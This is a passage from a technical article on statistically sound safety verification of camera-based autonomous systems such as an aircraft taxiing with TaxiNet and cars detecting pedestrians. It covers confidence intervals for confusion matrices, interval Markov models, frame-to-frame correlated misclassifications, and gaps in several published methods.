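and four Bonferroni-corrected intervals give 0.0026 to 0.0060. Without the guard, the range was 0.0069 to 0.0123. The two ranges do not overlap, and both are correct with a confidence of at least 90%. The rules for the guard came from a separate set of 5,554 images, so nobody fitted them to the images in the matrix.

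With the guard, the interval is narrower in absolute terms (0.0034 against 0.0054) but wider in relative terms. Its upper end is 2.3 times its lower end, compared with 1.8 times without the guard, because the guard makes the aircraft safer but leaves fewer errors from which to estimate the remaining risk (76 images with the dangerous label instead of 211).

An interval at a higher confidence level should contain the one at a lower level, but FACT's intervals for a third property, the probability that the guard rejects ten images in a row and the system aborts, did not follow this pattern. If the error level is divided in the same way, every entry interval grows with the confidence level, so the set $C$ grows too. Enlarging $C$ cannot raise the minimum or lower the maximum.

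Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimiser cannot handle such small probabilities, which they put at around one in a million. They add that the intervals may still be valid, because the ones at lower confidence levels could be wider than necessary. That is true if the optimiser's errors always put the limits outside the true minimum and maximum. If the optimiser stops before reaching the maximum, the upper limit is too low and the guarantee is lost. The intervals alone do not show which of these happened.

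The same problem affects a web server as well as the aircraft. In the example output on the University of York's *The FACT Confidence Interval Synthesiser* page, the upper end of the web server's interval falls from 0.99999986 at 98% confidence to 0.99999944 at 99%. In this case, the cause could be the search for a better division of the error level, which can settle on a different division at each confidence level.

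For the abort property, an engineer can avoid the optimiser. Let $q$ be the probability that the guard rejects an image. With $N = 4$, the aircraft needs at most four accepted images. While waiting for each one, it aborts with probability $q^{10}$ if the guard's decisions are independent, so the total abort probability is just under $4q^{10}$. The guard rejected 1,983 of 11,108 images, which gives a 95% interval for $q$ of 0.171 to 0.186 and an abort probability between about 0.9 and 2.0 in ten million. This range does widen as the confidence level rises.

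### Splitting the chain into fragments

Building the formula is a bottleneck, which fast parametric model checking (fPMC) addresses. *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation* (Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version for the probability of reaching a state. *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (Fang, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to until-formulas and expected costs, and tested it on 62 variants of models from the literature.

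The method divides the chain into fragments. A fragment is a group of states that a run can enter only through one state and leave only through designated exits. For each fragment, the program computes a formula for the probability of reaching each exit from the entrance. It then replaces the fragment with a single state that has these exit probabilities, and analyses the smaller chain. The result is a set of short formulas that refer to one another, which is often much faster to compute and evaluate than one large fraction.

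fPMC does not compute confidence intervals. It would replace the first stage of FACT, and the optimiser would still have to find the extremes of the result. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to use it for TaxiNet but found the tool not yet mature enough for their models. A later thesis by Alasmari has a chapter on confidence intervals for large parametric chains, which also covers how to find the highest confidence level at which a requirement can be verified.

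### Interval Markov models

The second route needs no formula. It attaches the intervals to the transitions themselves, which turns the chain into an interval Markov model, and computes the worst case by working backwards from failure. Let $V_k(s)$ be the largest possible probability of failing within $k$ steps from state $s$. For a failure state it is always 1, and for all other states $V_0(s) = 0$. Each round of worst-case value iteration computes

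$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{p \in C_s} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_k(s'),$$

where $C_s$ contains all the probability distributions over the next states that respect the intervals at $s$. After $N$ rounds, the value at the starting state is the upper limit for runs of $N$ steps. If runs have no fixed length, the program repeats the rounds until the values settle. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lower limit.

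A simple procedure computes the maximum in each round. It gives every successor its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability in order, starting with the successor from which failure is most likely and filling each one to its upper limit before moving to the next. No other distribution gives a larger sum, because moving probability from a more dangerous successor to a less dangerous one can only lower it.

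Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and points right, and TaxiNet has just reported "centre". The heading report now decides what happens. After "heading left" the aircraft turns further right, which is a heading error. After "straight" it drifts outwards, and the probability of a later failure is, let us say, 0.03. After "heading right" it turns back, and we take the probability of failure as zero. The joint 95% intervals for this row give:

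| Heading report | Failure probability afterwards | Lower limit | Upper limit | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.0909 | 0.1248 | 0.1248 |
| Straight | 0.03 | 0.3512 | 0.4039 | 0.3867 |
| Right | 0 | 0.4885 | 0.5429 | 0.4885 |

The lower limits add up to 0.9306, which leaves 0.0694 to distribute. Adding 0.0339 to "left" brings it to its upper limit. The remaining 0.0355 goes to "straight", and "right" stays at its lower limit. The worst-case failure probability is $0.1248 + 0.3867 \times 0.03 \approx 0.136$, compared with 0.118 for the estimated rates. Using all three upper limits would not give a probability distribution, since they add up to 1.07.

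For each state, the program does little more than sort a few successors, so this method can handle much longer runs than FACT can. It can also handle choices that have no probabilities, because in an interval MDP the program takes the largest value over the available actions as well as over the intervals. Cleaveland et al. and Peper et al. use interval MDPs for systems that navigate by camera.

Each transition in the aircraft model depends on a position report and a heading report. Multiplying the two intervals for every pair of reports would lose the condition that each row adds up to 1. The PRISM model of Păsăreanu and colleagues avoids this by drawing the position report first and the heading report in a separate step. Each step then uses one row of one matrix, so the program can enforce the condition.

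### Lower limits of zero

A label that never occurred has an interval that starts at zero, which some algorithms do not accept. In the definition Cleaveland and colleagues use, a transition's lower limit must be above zero unless the transition is impossible, in which case both limits are zero. They explain that the algorithms they rely on need the same graph of possible transitions for every choice of probabilities within the intervals.

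In a model with a loop, the failure probability can jump when a transition disappears from the graph. The robot that waits at a kerb eventually drives into traffic with probability $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the probability per image that it drives off and $b$ is the probability per image that it turns back. If $b$ is zero, the failure probability is 1 for any positive $a$, however small. If $a$ is also zero, the robot waits for ever and the failure probability is 0.

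Lower limits of zero cause no problem for runs of fixed length, because value iteration over $N$ steps only multiplies and adds. For runs of unlimited length, an engineer whose software rejects zero can use a very small positive lower limit instead. This slightly changes the set of models and excludes the true model if the true rate is zero. The engineer should therefore repeat the calculation with an even smaller limit and check that the result barely changes.

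The software would also accept zero for both limits, but the model would again give zero probability to an error that did not occur in the test.

### One row for many states

The two routes can give different answers when several states of the system use the same row of the matrix. Suppose a car approaches a railway crossing with a queue of traffic just beyond it. If the classifier misses the queue in the first image but detects it in the second, the car drives onto the tracks and then stops there. This failure has probability $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the miss rate.

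Suppose the interval for $q$ is 0.3 to 0.7. The symbolic route uses the same $q$ for both images, so the failure probability is $q(1-q)$. This is 0.21 at both ends of the interval and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $q = 0.5$, so the failure probability lies between 0.21 and 0.25. Evaluating only the ends would miss the maximum, so FACT needs an optimiser.

Value iteration chooses the worst rate separately in each state. It takes a miss rate of 0.7 for the first image and 0.3 for the second, which gives $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. The lowest value is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. The range from 0.09 to 0.49 is ten times as wide as the symbolic one. It is still a valid interval because it allows for a constant rate, but most of it is impossible if both images have the same miss rate.

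In the car model of Badithela and colleagues, 715 states share one row, so this effect could be large, depending on the specification. When failure requires three misses in a row, a higher miss rate makes failure more likely at every step, so value iteration uses the upper limit each time and both routes give the same result. They differ when the same error is harmful in one state and helpful in another. For example, a false "object" label makes a fast car brake for a pedestrian but keeps a slow one moving.

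Calinescu and colleagues cite a result that seems to contradict this. For interval Markov chains, the extreme probabilities of eventually reaching a state are the same whether the transition probabilities are fixed for the whole run or can change at every step. That result gives each state its own intervals and concerns only whether a state's probabilities may change between visits. The car at the railway crossing is in a different state for each image, and value iteration ignores the link between the two states.

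An engineer can recover much of the lost precision by dividing the interval. For example, if $q$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the interval can be divided into four pieces of width 0.1. Running value iteration on each piece and taking the lowest and highest results gives a range of 0.18 to 0.30. With pieces of width 0.01, the range is 0.207 to 0.255, close to the symbolic answer. This needs no further correction for multiple intervals, because the pieces together make up the original interval. But each additional rate that the engineer divides multiplies the number of runs, so this is practical only for a few rates.

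Unlike the symbolic range, the wider range also covers the case where the miss rate differs between the two images, as long as both rates lie within the interval.

### The full heading-error probability

When the less likely reports are included, the probability of a heading error within two moves depends on six rows of the two matrices. Merging the position labels leaves three entries in each row, so there are 18 intervals, each with an error level of $0.05/18$.

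For a centred aircraft, the upper limits are 0.859 for the report "centre" and 0.015 for "left", and the lower limit for "right" is 0.132. These three add up to slightly more than 1. The worst case keeps "left" at its upper limit, because it nearly always causes a right turn, and reduces "centre" to 0.853. The other rows work in the same way:

| Event | Estimate | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
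| First right turn | 0.2657 | 0.244 | 0.289 |
| Second right turn | 0.0368 | 0.0276 | 0.0489 |
| Both right turns | 0.0098 | 0.0067 | 0.0141 |

Two left turns add at most 0.0002, mostly through the mislabeling of a left-pointing aircraft as "heading right", an error that never occurred in the test. The guaranteed 95% interval for the whole heading-error probability is therefore about 0.0067 to 0.0144, compared with 0.0085 to 0.0113 from the delta method.

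Both routes give this result to within about 0.00001. Value iteration is slightly less constrained than the symbolic route because the same two rows determine the first right turn and the first left turn, but left turns affect the result too little here for the difference to matter. Most of the interval's width comes from the second right turn, whose upper limit is 1.8 times its lower limit.

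## Misclassifications that persist from frame to frame

The interval of 0.0067 to 0.0144 for the taxiing aircraft accounts for error in the confusion matrix's rates but not in how the chain combines them. The chain multiplies the rate for one image by the rate for the next, which is correct only if the first image's label carries no information about the second's beyond what the state contains.

The car model of Badithela and colleagues draws each new label independently from the same row of the confusion matrix. But successive images show the same pedestrian in nearly the same light, from a few metres closer. If the pedestrian's coat blends into a hedge in one image, it probably does in the next. Likewise, in the interval model of Cleaveland and colleagues, the detection probability depends only on the present state. In one of their two case studies, the simulated detector flips a weighted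 coin at each step, so that comparison could not reveal the effect of persistent errors.

*The missing link* (2021), a work on safety arguments for automated driving, points out that the hazard is a sequence of misperceptions, while the component works on single frames. The safety argument therefore needs a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of the sequence using the single-frame probabilities. For the system that fails after three misses in a row, $p^3$ is such an expression, but it assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame.

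### Three misses of the same pedestrian

If the miss rate is 0.05 and images are independent, the probability of missing a pedestrian in all three images is 0.000125. Miss rates may instead differ between pedestrians, while staying the same for all images of one person and still averaging 0.05 over all pedestrians. A Beta distribution with parameters $a = 0.2$ and $b = 3.8$ describes one such population. More than half of its pedestrians have a miss rate below 1%, and about 8% have one above 20%. The correlation between misses in two images of the same pedestrian is $1/(a+b+1) = 0.2$.

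The probability of three misses is the average of the cubed miss rate:

$$E[p^3] = \frac{a}{a+b}\cdot\frac{a+1}{a+b+1}\cdot\frac{a+2}{a+b+2} = 0.05 \times 0.24 \times 0.367 = 0.0044.$$

This is about 35 times the estimate that assumes independence and six times the upper end of that estimate's 95% interval, 0.00073. The probability is higher because each miss makes it more likely that the pedestrian is hard to see. The probability of a miss is 0.05 in the first frame, 0.24 after one miss, and 0.37 after two. The 8% of pedestrians with miss rates above 20% account for 93% of the failures.

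A correlation of 0.2 does not by itself determine the failure probability. Other distributions of per-pedestrian miss rates with the same mean and correlation give values from 0.0029 to 0.0105. The probability is lowest when the detector misses about a fifth of pedestrians 24% of the time and never misses the rest. It is highest when the detector never sees about 1% of pedestrians and misses the others 4% of the time.

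Value iteration can use a different rate at every step, but it covers misclassifications that persist from frame to frame only if the miss rate, given everything earlier in the run, stays within the interval. Here the interval is 0.024 to 0.090, and the miss rates after one and two misses are far outside it.

### Bounds without any assumption about dependence

If nothing is known about how $n$ errors with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ depend on one another, the probability that all of them occur satisfies the Fréchet bounds

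$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\Big) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{all}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i .$$

If the system fails after three misses in a row and the miss rate is 0.05, the failure probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.05. It is 0.05 if the detector misses the same 5% of pedestrians in every image and never misses the rest, and 0 if three misses never occur in a row. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies misses in which the detector loses an object in a single frame and finds it in the frames before and after. If all misses were like that, the system would never fail. As with the aircraft's position and heading reports, more test images do not narrow this range.

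For the aircraft, the estimated probability is 0.266 for the first right turn and 0.037 for the second. If both estimates are correct as averages over the same mix of light and weather, the probability of two right turns is at most 0.037. That bound is more than twice the guaranteed upper limit of 0.0144, which was calculated by treating the images as independent.

Dependence can also make a system safer. This happens when a single wrong label is enough for failure. The corresponding bounds are

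$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; \Pr(\text{at least one}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\; \sum_i p_i\Big).$$

The car that starts at speed 10 needs ten suitable labels in a row to stop for a pedestrian, and it fails with probability 0.91 if the labels are independent. If the classifier gave a pedestrian the same label in all ten images, the car would stop correctly whenever that label was "pedestrian", and the failure probability would drop to 5/15, or 0.33. The errors would be as frequent as before but concentrated in fewer runs. For the car with a maximum speed of 1, only the last label matters, so dependence between labels has no effect.

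### Reading the camera again

The aircraft's run-time guard aborts after ten rejected images in a row. If the images are rejected independently, each at the measured rate of 0.179, the probability that ten given images are all rejected is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million.

Independence is especially doubtful here. The aircraft does not move in the model between readings, so the camera photographs the same scene again a moment later, and the network always gives identical images the same classification. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that a series of failed checks could indicate a serious sensor failure or bad weather, either of which would affect all ten images.

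If the rejection rate varies between scenes according to a Beta distribution with parameters 0.716 and 3.284, which gives the same correlation of 0.2, the probability of ten rejections is 0.0014, about 40,000 times the figure under independence. If the guard always repeats its first verdict, the probability is 0.179. An abort may be a safe outcome, but a team that assumes independence would plan for one abort in every 30 million attempts to get a usable image, while the Beta distribution implies one in 700.

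### How long real errors last

Most published measurements of persistence concern object detection and tracking. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) tracks the errors for each object over time in two public collections of driving recordings, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. One detector failed to match a vehicle directly ahead in 38 nuScenes frames, which are half a second apart. Its overall miss rate for cars was 0.40, and 38 independent misses at that rate would have a probability below $10^{-15}$. On Argoverse 2, the same detector failed to match a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds. A different system reported a phantom object for 19 seconds.

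These illustrative cases show that long runs of errors occur, but not how often. Some of the persistence may come from distance, which a confusion matrix parametrised by distance would capture. Kaul and colleagues count an object as missed if its reported centre is more than 2 metres off, so a steady position error can be counted as a long run of misses.

They also found that persistence can change the ranking of two systems. On nuScenes, the tracker AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than the detector CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172). But its phantoms lasted longer, and the total unnecessary braking they would cause was about 50% greater.

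Errors can also persist in trajectory prediction, which forecasts how other road users will move. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) reports that prediction errors alternate between a low-risk and a high-risk mode, and that the high-risk mode lasts for several steps in dense traffic, behind obstructions or during abrupt manoeuvres. According to *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), modes tend to last long on highways and change often at urban intersections. Classification errors need not follow the same pattern, but if they do, a correlation measured on one kind of road may be wrong for another.

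The evidence for persistent misses varies in strength. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) gave each object in a vehicle tracker a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", that changes as a Markov chain. In their worked example, a car goes undetected for three frames, and the tracker estimates the probability that it still exists. That probability falls from 0.999 to 0.11 if misses are independent with a rate of 0.05, but only to 0.875 if misses are persistent. The smaller drop implies that the probability of missing an existing car three times in a row is about 0.007, compared with 0.000125 under independence.

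Those parameters were assumed. On recordings with 281 vehicles, the hidden state raised a standard tracking score from 73.4 to 74.7 for a simple detector and from 86.4 to 86.6 for a strong one. Motro and Ghosh do not count the second difference as an effect. They suggest that the strong detector left few unexpected misses, because the tracker already accounted for objects hidden behind others. Allowing for persistent false detections raised the score far more, from 60.6 to 74.7 for the simple detector and from 81.4 to 86.6 for the strong one.

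For a safety model, the length of runs of consecutive errors is more useful than a tracking score. *Following the Flow* (2026), which studies small objects seen by event cameras (cameras that record changes in brightness), reports the average length of unbroken detection and the longest run of misses for each target. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used simulation to show how much such runs matter. They replaced the perception system of the driving software Apollo with a two-state Markov chain (detected or not detected) and varied the share of time in each state and the average time before a change. The simulated car had to follow another vehicle to a red light.

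The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate only up to about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short. Many short errors were worse than a few long ones, however, when the software detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated the detection as a new object. These errors prevented it from estimating the pedestrian's speed. Safety declined as they became more frequent, and at a rate near one half the car did not brake.

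### Correlated images in the test set

Persistence also causes a separate problem in the test data. The intervals for the matrix entries are valid if the test images are independent, even when the labels in a run depend on one another. Filling the matrix with video frames makes these intervals too narrow, even for a system that uses only one image.

Suppose the test contains $m$ images of each pedestrian and the correlation between two images of the same pedestrian is $\rho$. The variance of the estimated miss rate is then larger than for independent images by the design effect

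$$1 + (m-1)\rho .$$

The 1 comes from the variances of the single images, and the other term comes from each image's correlation with $m-1$ others. If the 200 test images, of which the classifier missed 10, show about 33 pedestrians six times each, and $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is 2, and the test contains about as much information as 100 independent images with 5 misses. The 95% interval for the miss rate widens from 0.024–0.090 to about 0.016–0.113, and the upper limit for the probability of three independent misses doubles to 0.0014.

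Filming each pedestrian for longer soon adds little information. With $\rho = 0.2$, even an endless recording of one person is equivalent to at most $1/\rho = 5$ independent images. The YOLOv3 matrix came from 85 scenes with 40 labelled frames each. If the correlation within a scene were also 0.2, the design effect would be 8.8, and the 3,400 frames would be equivalent to about 386 independent images.

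The adjusted interval is approximate, since $\rho$ is an estimate too. If the pedestrians are independent, a team that needs guaranteed coverage can pick one image of each pedestrian at random and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval from those images. This interval is much less precise. With 2 misses among 33 pedestrians, it runs from 0.007 to 0.20.

Resampling avoids estimating $\rho$. The program runs the bootstrap as before but draws whole tracks, where a track is the sequence of images of one object. If pedestrians in the same drive share the same rain or low sun, it has to draw whole drives instead. The number of tracks or drives then limits the precision, however many frames they contain. If all 10 misses belong to two of the 33 pedestrians, 13% of the redrawn test sets contain neither of them, so the lower end of the interval is zero.

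### Models that remember earlier errors

The simplest change to the chain is to add the previous label to the state. The matrix then needs a separate row for each combination of true state and previous label. It grows from 9 entries to 27 for three labels, and from 225 to 3,375 for TaxiNet's pairs of position and heading.

The rows that matter most, those for images that follow a miss, have the least data. If a test on 200 images contains 10 misses, at most 10 images follow a miss. If the detector misses again in two of 10 such images, the 95% interval for the repeat rate runs from 0.025 to 0.56. The test frames also need the same time spacing as the system's own images, because errors half a second apart are likely to be less correlated than errors a tenth of a second apart.

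Conditioning on only one earlier label may not be enough. The table compares three models, the last two of which use a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring images. In its second example, from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

| Event | Independent labels | Previous label remembered | Fixed rate for each object or scene |
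|---|---|---|---|
| 3 misses, rate 0.05 | 0.000125 | 0.0029 | 0.0044 |
| 14 misses, rate 0.05 | $6 \times 10^{-19}$ | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.00004 |
| 10 rejected images, rate 0.179 | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.000012 | 0.0014 |

A model that uses only the most recent label gives about two thirds of the true probability of three misses. If some objects are permanently hard to see, its probability for fourteen misses is still about 90,000 times too low, because it does not account for any miss before the latest one.

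If the cause of the persistence is known, the engineer can add it to the state instead. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) describes a surveillance video in which a detector began to undercount a group of people as they walked into a dark part of the scene. A model that included lighting in its state would use one confusion matrix for light conditions and another for dark ones. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) likewise recommends splitting the data by common cause when failures are not independent, and warns that dependence is hard to estimate from rare failures.

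Suppose one pedestrian in ten stands in the dark, where the miss rate is 0.342, and the rate for the others is 0.0175. The average is again 0.05 and the correlation 0.2. Three misses have a probability of

$$0.9 \times 0.0175^3 + 0.1 \times 0.342^3 \approx 0.0040,$$

and nearly all of it comes from the dark. A test on 200 different pedestrians would include about 20 in the dark, with perhaps 7 misses. The 95% interval for that row is 0.15 to 0.59, so the failure probability could be anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.021. The team should therefore collect many more images in the dark than their share of traffic would suggest, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs on the road. If the condition can change during a run, the chain also needs the probabilities of those changes.

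This works only if the team records the right condition. In the data from *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, the error modes corresponded only weakly to anything visible in the scene. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* uses a hidden Markov model to infer such modes from the sequence of errors. The model's estimated transition probabilities are not simple proportions of counts, so Clopper–Pearson intervals do not apply to them.

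The remaining option is to treat each track as a single trial and compute a binomial interval from the number of tracks that contain three misses in a row at the decisive distance. This method assumes that tracks are independent of one another and needs no model of the dependence within a track, but it requires far more pedestrians. Suppose a team wants to show with 95% confidence that the probability of three misses in a row is below 0.001. If it assumes that images are independent, it needs 29 images without a miss, which is enough to show that the miss rate is below 0.1 and its cube below 0.001. Without that assumption, it needs 2,995 pedestrians, none of whom the detector misses three times in a row.

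The recorded approach must also match the one the car would make. This is easy for the three-miss system, because the car keeps driving the same way until the first detection. If a car adjusts its speed after every label, its earlier errors affect where it takes the next image, and a recording made at constant speed does not contain that image.

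## Different states in one row, and conditions that change after testing

Splitting a row by lighting, as with the pedestrians in the dark, accounts for one hidden difference between images that share a true label. Distance is another, and it matters for safety because a controller's decision at one distance may determine the outcome of the whole run.

### One rate for two distances

Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians at 10 metres and 20% at 30 metres, and a test has 1,000 images from each distance. The detector misses 210 of the 2,000 pedestrians, so the row's miss rate is 0.105. A fast car must begin to brake at about 30 metres, and it fails if the detector misses the pedestrian in all three images taken there. Even if misses are independent, the chain built from this row gives a failure probability of $0.105^3 \approx 0.0012$, while the true value is $0.2^3 = 0.008$, about seven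 times as high.

The confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0.092 to 0.119, so the upper limit for the failure probability is 0.0017, about a fifth of the true value. More test images in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around 0.105.

The result also depends on which distances the team photographed. If 90% of the images were taken from 10 metres away, the row's miss rate would be about 0.029, and the estimated failure probability would be over 300 times too low. The class balance doesn't affect a row's rates, but the mix of states inside the row does.

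For a slow car that decides at 10 metres, the average instead overestimates the risk. The true probability of three misses is one in a million, and the row's estimate is more than a thousand times higher.

Real detectors show smaller differences of the same kind. PointPillars detects 76% of objects other than pedestrians overall, but 62% of those between 41 and 50 metres away. The probability of three independent misses in a row is therefore 0.014 overall and 0.055 in that range. A separate matrix for each distance range removes most of this error, but some remains because each range still contains many distances.

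### Widening a row for the states inside it

Cleaveland and colleagues call such a range a bin. Their paper, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking* (final version September 2025), separates two uncertainties about a bin's detection probability. The bin's average detection probability is estimated from a finite number of images, so the estimate has sampling error. The states in the bin also have different detection probabilities, so even the exact average would be wrong for most of them. Collecting more images reduces only the sampling error.

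For the sampling error, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin at an error level of $\alpha/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of bins. For the variation inside the bins, they use logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve for the detection probability as a function of the state:

$$\Pr(\text{detected} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b \cdot s)}}.$$

They then widen each bin's interval according to how much the fitted curve varies within the bin. The regression helps because a bin may contain hundreds of images but hardly any from exactly the same state.

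Let $\bar p$ be the average detection probability in a bin, and let $w$ be the largest difference between the detection probabilities of any two states in it. No state's probability can differ from the average by more than $w$, so if the interval $[\ell, u]$ contains $\bar p$, the enlarged interval $[\ell - w,\; u + w]$ contains the detection probability of every state in the bin. The worst case in the interval MDP can then include every image being taken at the least favourable point in the bin.

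For example, suppose a miss curve rises from 0.15 at 25 metres to 0.20 at 30 metres and 0.26 at 35 metres. A bin that covers this range has 80 misses in 400 images. If it is one of ten bins and the joint error level is 0.05, its Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.15 to 0.26. Widening the interval on each side by the curve's spread of 0.11 gives 0.04 to 0.37. This raises the upper limit on the probability of three misses in a row from 0.018 to 0.051.

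Smaller bins have less variation inside them, but they also have fewer images. If the team halves all the bins, the 30 to 35 metre bin has 200 images with about 46 misses. The spread in it falls to 0.06, but the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval rises to 0.33, so the enlarged interval ends at 0.39, which is slightly worse than before. Halving the bins helps only when the team has far more images.

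Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the resulting model is conservative with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, meaning that it includes the behaviour of the real system. Their theorem assumes that the fitted regression curve does not understate the variation inside a bin, and $\alpha$ does not include the chance that this assumption is false.

The assumption can fail when a detector has a narrow weak spot. Suppose a road sign partly hides pedestrians within one metre near the middle of the bin, so the detector misses 80% of them there and 13% elsewhere. The average is still 0.20, but a smooth curve through these data is almost flat, so the interval barely widens and its upper end stays near 0.26. A team can look for weak spots by plotting the miss rate in steps much narrower than the bins, although each step then has few images.

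Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. In the version with a synthetic detector, they set the detection probabilities themselves, so they knew how much those probabilities varied within each bin. The method's assumptions are easiest to satisfy in this version.

The other version uses YOLO11, a recent object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. In 500 data-collection runs, the car drove towards the obstacle at a constant 6 metres per second, which produced about 181,000 data points. In 500 further runs, the car braked in response to the detector, and it crashed in 330 of them. The observed crash rate is 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.70. A model whose upper limit for the crash probability was below 0.62 would contradict these runs.

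This is a demanding test for a method claimed to be conservative, because the detector is a real network and the runs are separate from the data used to build the model. But at a crash rate of two thirds, ordinary misses cause most failures. Safety claims usually concern failure probabilities hundreds or thousands of times smaller, where a rare persistent error can be the main cause, and these runs provide little evidence about that case.

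The 181,000 images also come from only 500 approaches, about 362 from each. If they fell evenly into ten bins, each bin would have about 36 images from every approach. With a correlation of 0.2 between images of the same approach, the design effect would be 8, and the Clopper–Pearson intervals should be nearly three times as wide as those the formula gives. The widening for variation inside the bin may hide this error, but the proof doesn't rely on that.

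Another way to handle variation inside a row is to use data to set the boundaries between regions. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the state space into regions chosen to keep the error bounds small. It computes each region's bound by conformal prediction, which takes a high quantile of earlier errors as the limit for new ones, and combines these bounds with a union bound. The method uses errors along whole trajectories to give, with high confidence, the set of states the system can reach, so it suits continuous estimates such as position better than labels such as "pedestrian". For labels, an engineer would still need rates for each region.

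### Carrying a guarantee to a new environment

Both uncertainties concern the conditions in which the team collected its images. Peper and colleagues add a check for whether a guarantee from one environment still applies in another.

In their model, an environment $E$ is a probability distribution over everything that affects the image apart from the system's state, such as lighting. At each time step, the system draws a new value from $E$, the camera takes an image, a network estimates the state, and a known controller acts on the estimate. Drawing a new value at every step makes the errors independent over time, given the state, so the model does not cover fog that lasts for a whole run.

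Dividing the state space into tiles makes the model finite. Each state of the interval MDP consists of the tile the system is in and the tile or error class of the estimate. The probability of each estimate has a Clopper–Pearson interval. The next tile depends on the system's exact position within the current one, which the model doesn't include. A program therefore applies the controller and the equations of motion to the corners of the current tile and allows every next tile within the resulting range, and the model checker uses the worst of these.

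Checking the corners finds the full range only if the movement changes steadily across the tile. A neural controller may choose the same action at every corner and a different one in the middle. The printed algorithm also subtracts the new position from the old one and then adds the difference to the old position, which moves the system backwards. This is presumably a misprint, but anyone who implements the algorithm as printed will reproduce the error.

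The safety theorem assumes that the interval MDP contains the true system with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Under this assumption, the bound follows by the same argument as for any joint intervals. But Algorithm 1, which computes the intervals, does not guarantee that the assumption holds.

The algorithm divides $\alpha$ among the possible estimates but not among the states, the same gap as in the mountain-car experiment. Peper and colleagues' other experiment has 576 states, and at $\alpha = 0.05$, up to 29 of them on average may have an interval that fails. Cleaveland and colleagues divide by the number of states, which is enough because their detector either detects or misses and so needs only one interval per state. Peper and colleagues' bound on safety may still hold if a few intervals fail, since those intervals may be for states that the system rarely visits or may err on the safe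 side, but nothing then supports the 95% confidence level.

The intervals also treat a tile as a single state. Peper and colleagues place the system in each tile and record a fixed number of estimates, but they do not widen the intervals for variation inside the tile. If the estimates become worse towards one edge, the interval can be wrong there even with unlimited data.

If the unseen estimates that Algorithm 1 leaves out are given intervals, the model gains transitions with a lower limit of zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) deals with such models. For nonlinear systems, it uses a known limit on how fast the dynamics can vary to add transitions absent from the sampled data, whose intervals may also have a lower limit of zero.

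### A Bayesian check of the new conditions

Suppose the system moves to a new environment $E'$ and the team records some runs there. For each tile, Peper and colleagues draw many sets of probabilities from the Dirichlet posterior given by a uniform prior and the new counts. The share of draws that lie within the tile's old intervals is the tile's conformance confidence. It estimates the probability, given the new data, that the old intervals still contain the tile's true rates.

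If the old intervals contain all the new rates, the old safety bound applies in the new environment. This is true whether or not the intervals were correct for the old environment, so $\alpha$ does not appear in the second theorem. The confidence in that theorem is a probability over new data sets, but the check computes a posterior probability from one data set and a prior.

The prior can have a large influence. In one of their examples, the new data for a tile contain 28 estimates, which fall into four of the 11 error classes. The uniform prior adds one count to each class, so the seven unobserved classes together receive an average of 7/39, or 18%, of the posterior probability. If the old model treated any of these seven classes as impossible, no draw from this posterior would fit that model, and the conformance confidence would be zero.

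The printed version of the check avoids this by counting only the estimates that occur in the data. An estimate that occurs for the first time in the new environment then has no old interval for comparison, although it may be the clearest sign that conditions have changed. (The same algorithm reads its counts from the old training data instead of the new data, which must be another misprint, since the check would otherwise compare the model with itself.)

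The second theorem also requires all the tiles to conform at once. The tiles have separate posteriors, so the probability that they all conform is the product of their conformance confidences. With 576 tiles at 0.999 each, the product is only 0.56. Peper and colleagues instead use the median confidence, because tiles with little new data have very low confidences, which would make the minimum very low.

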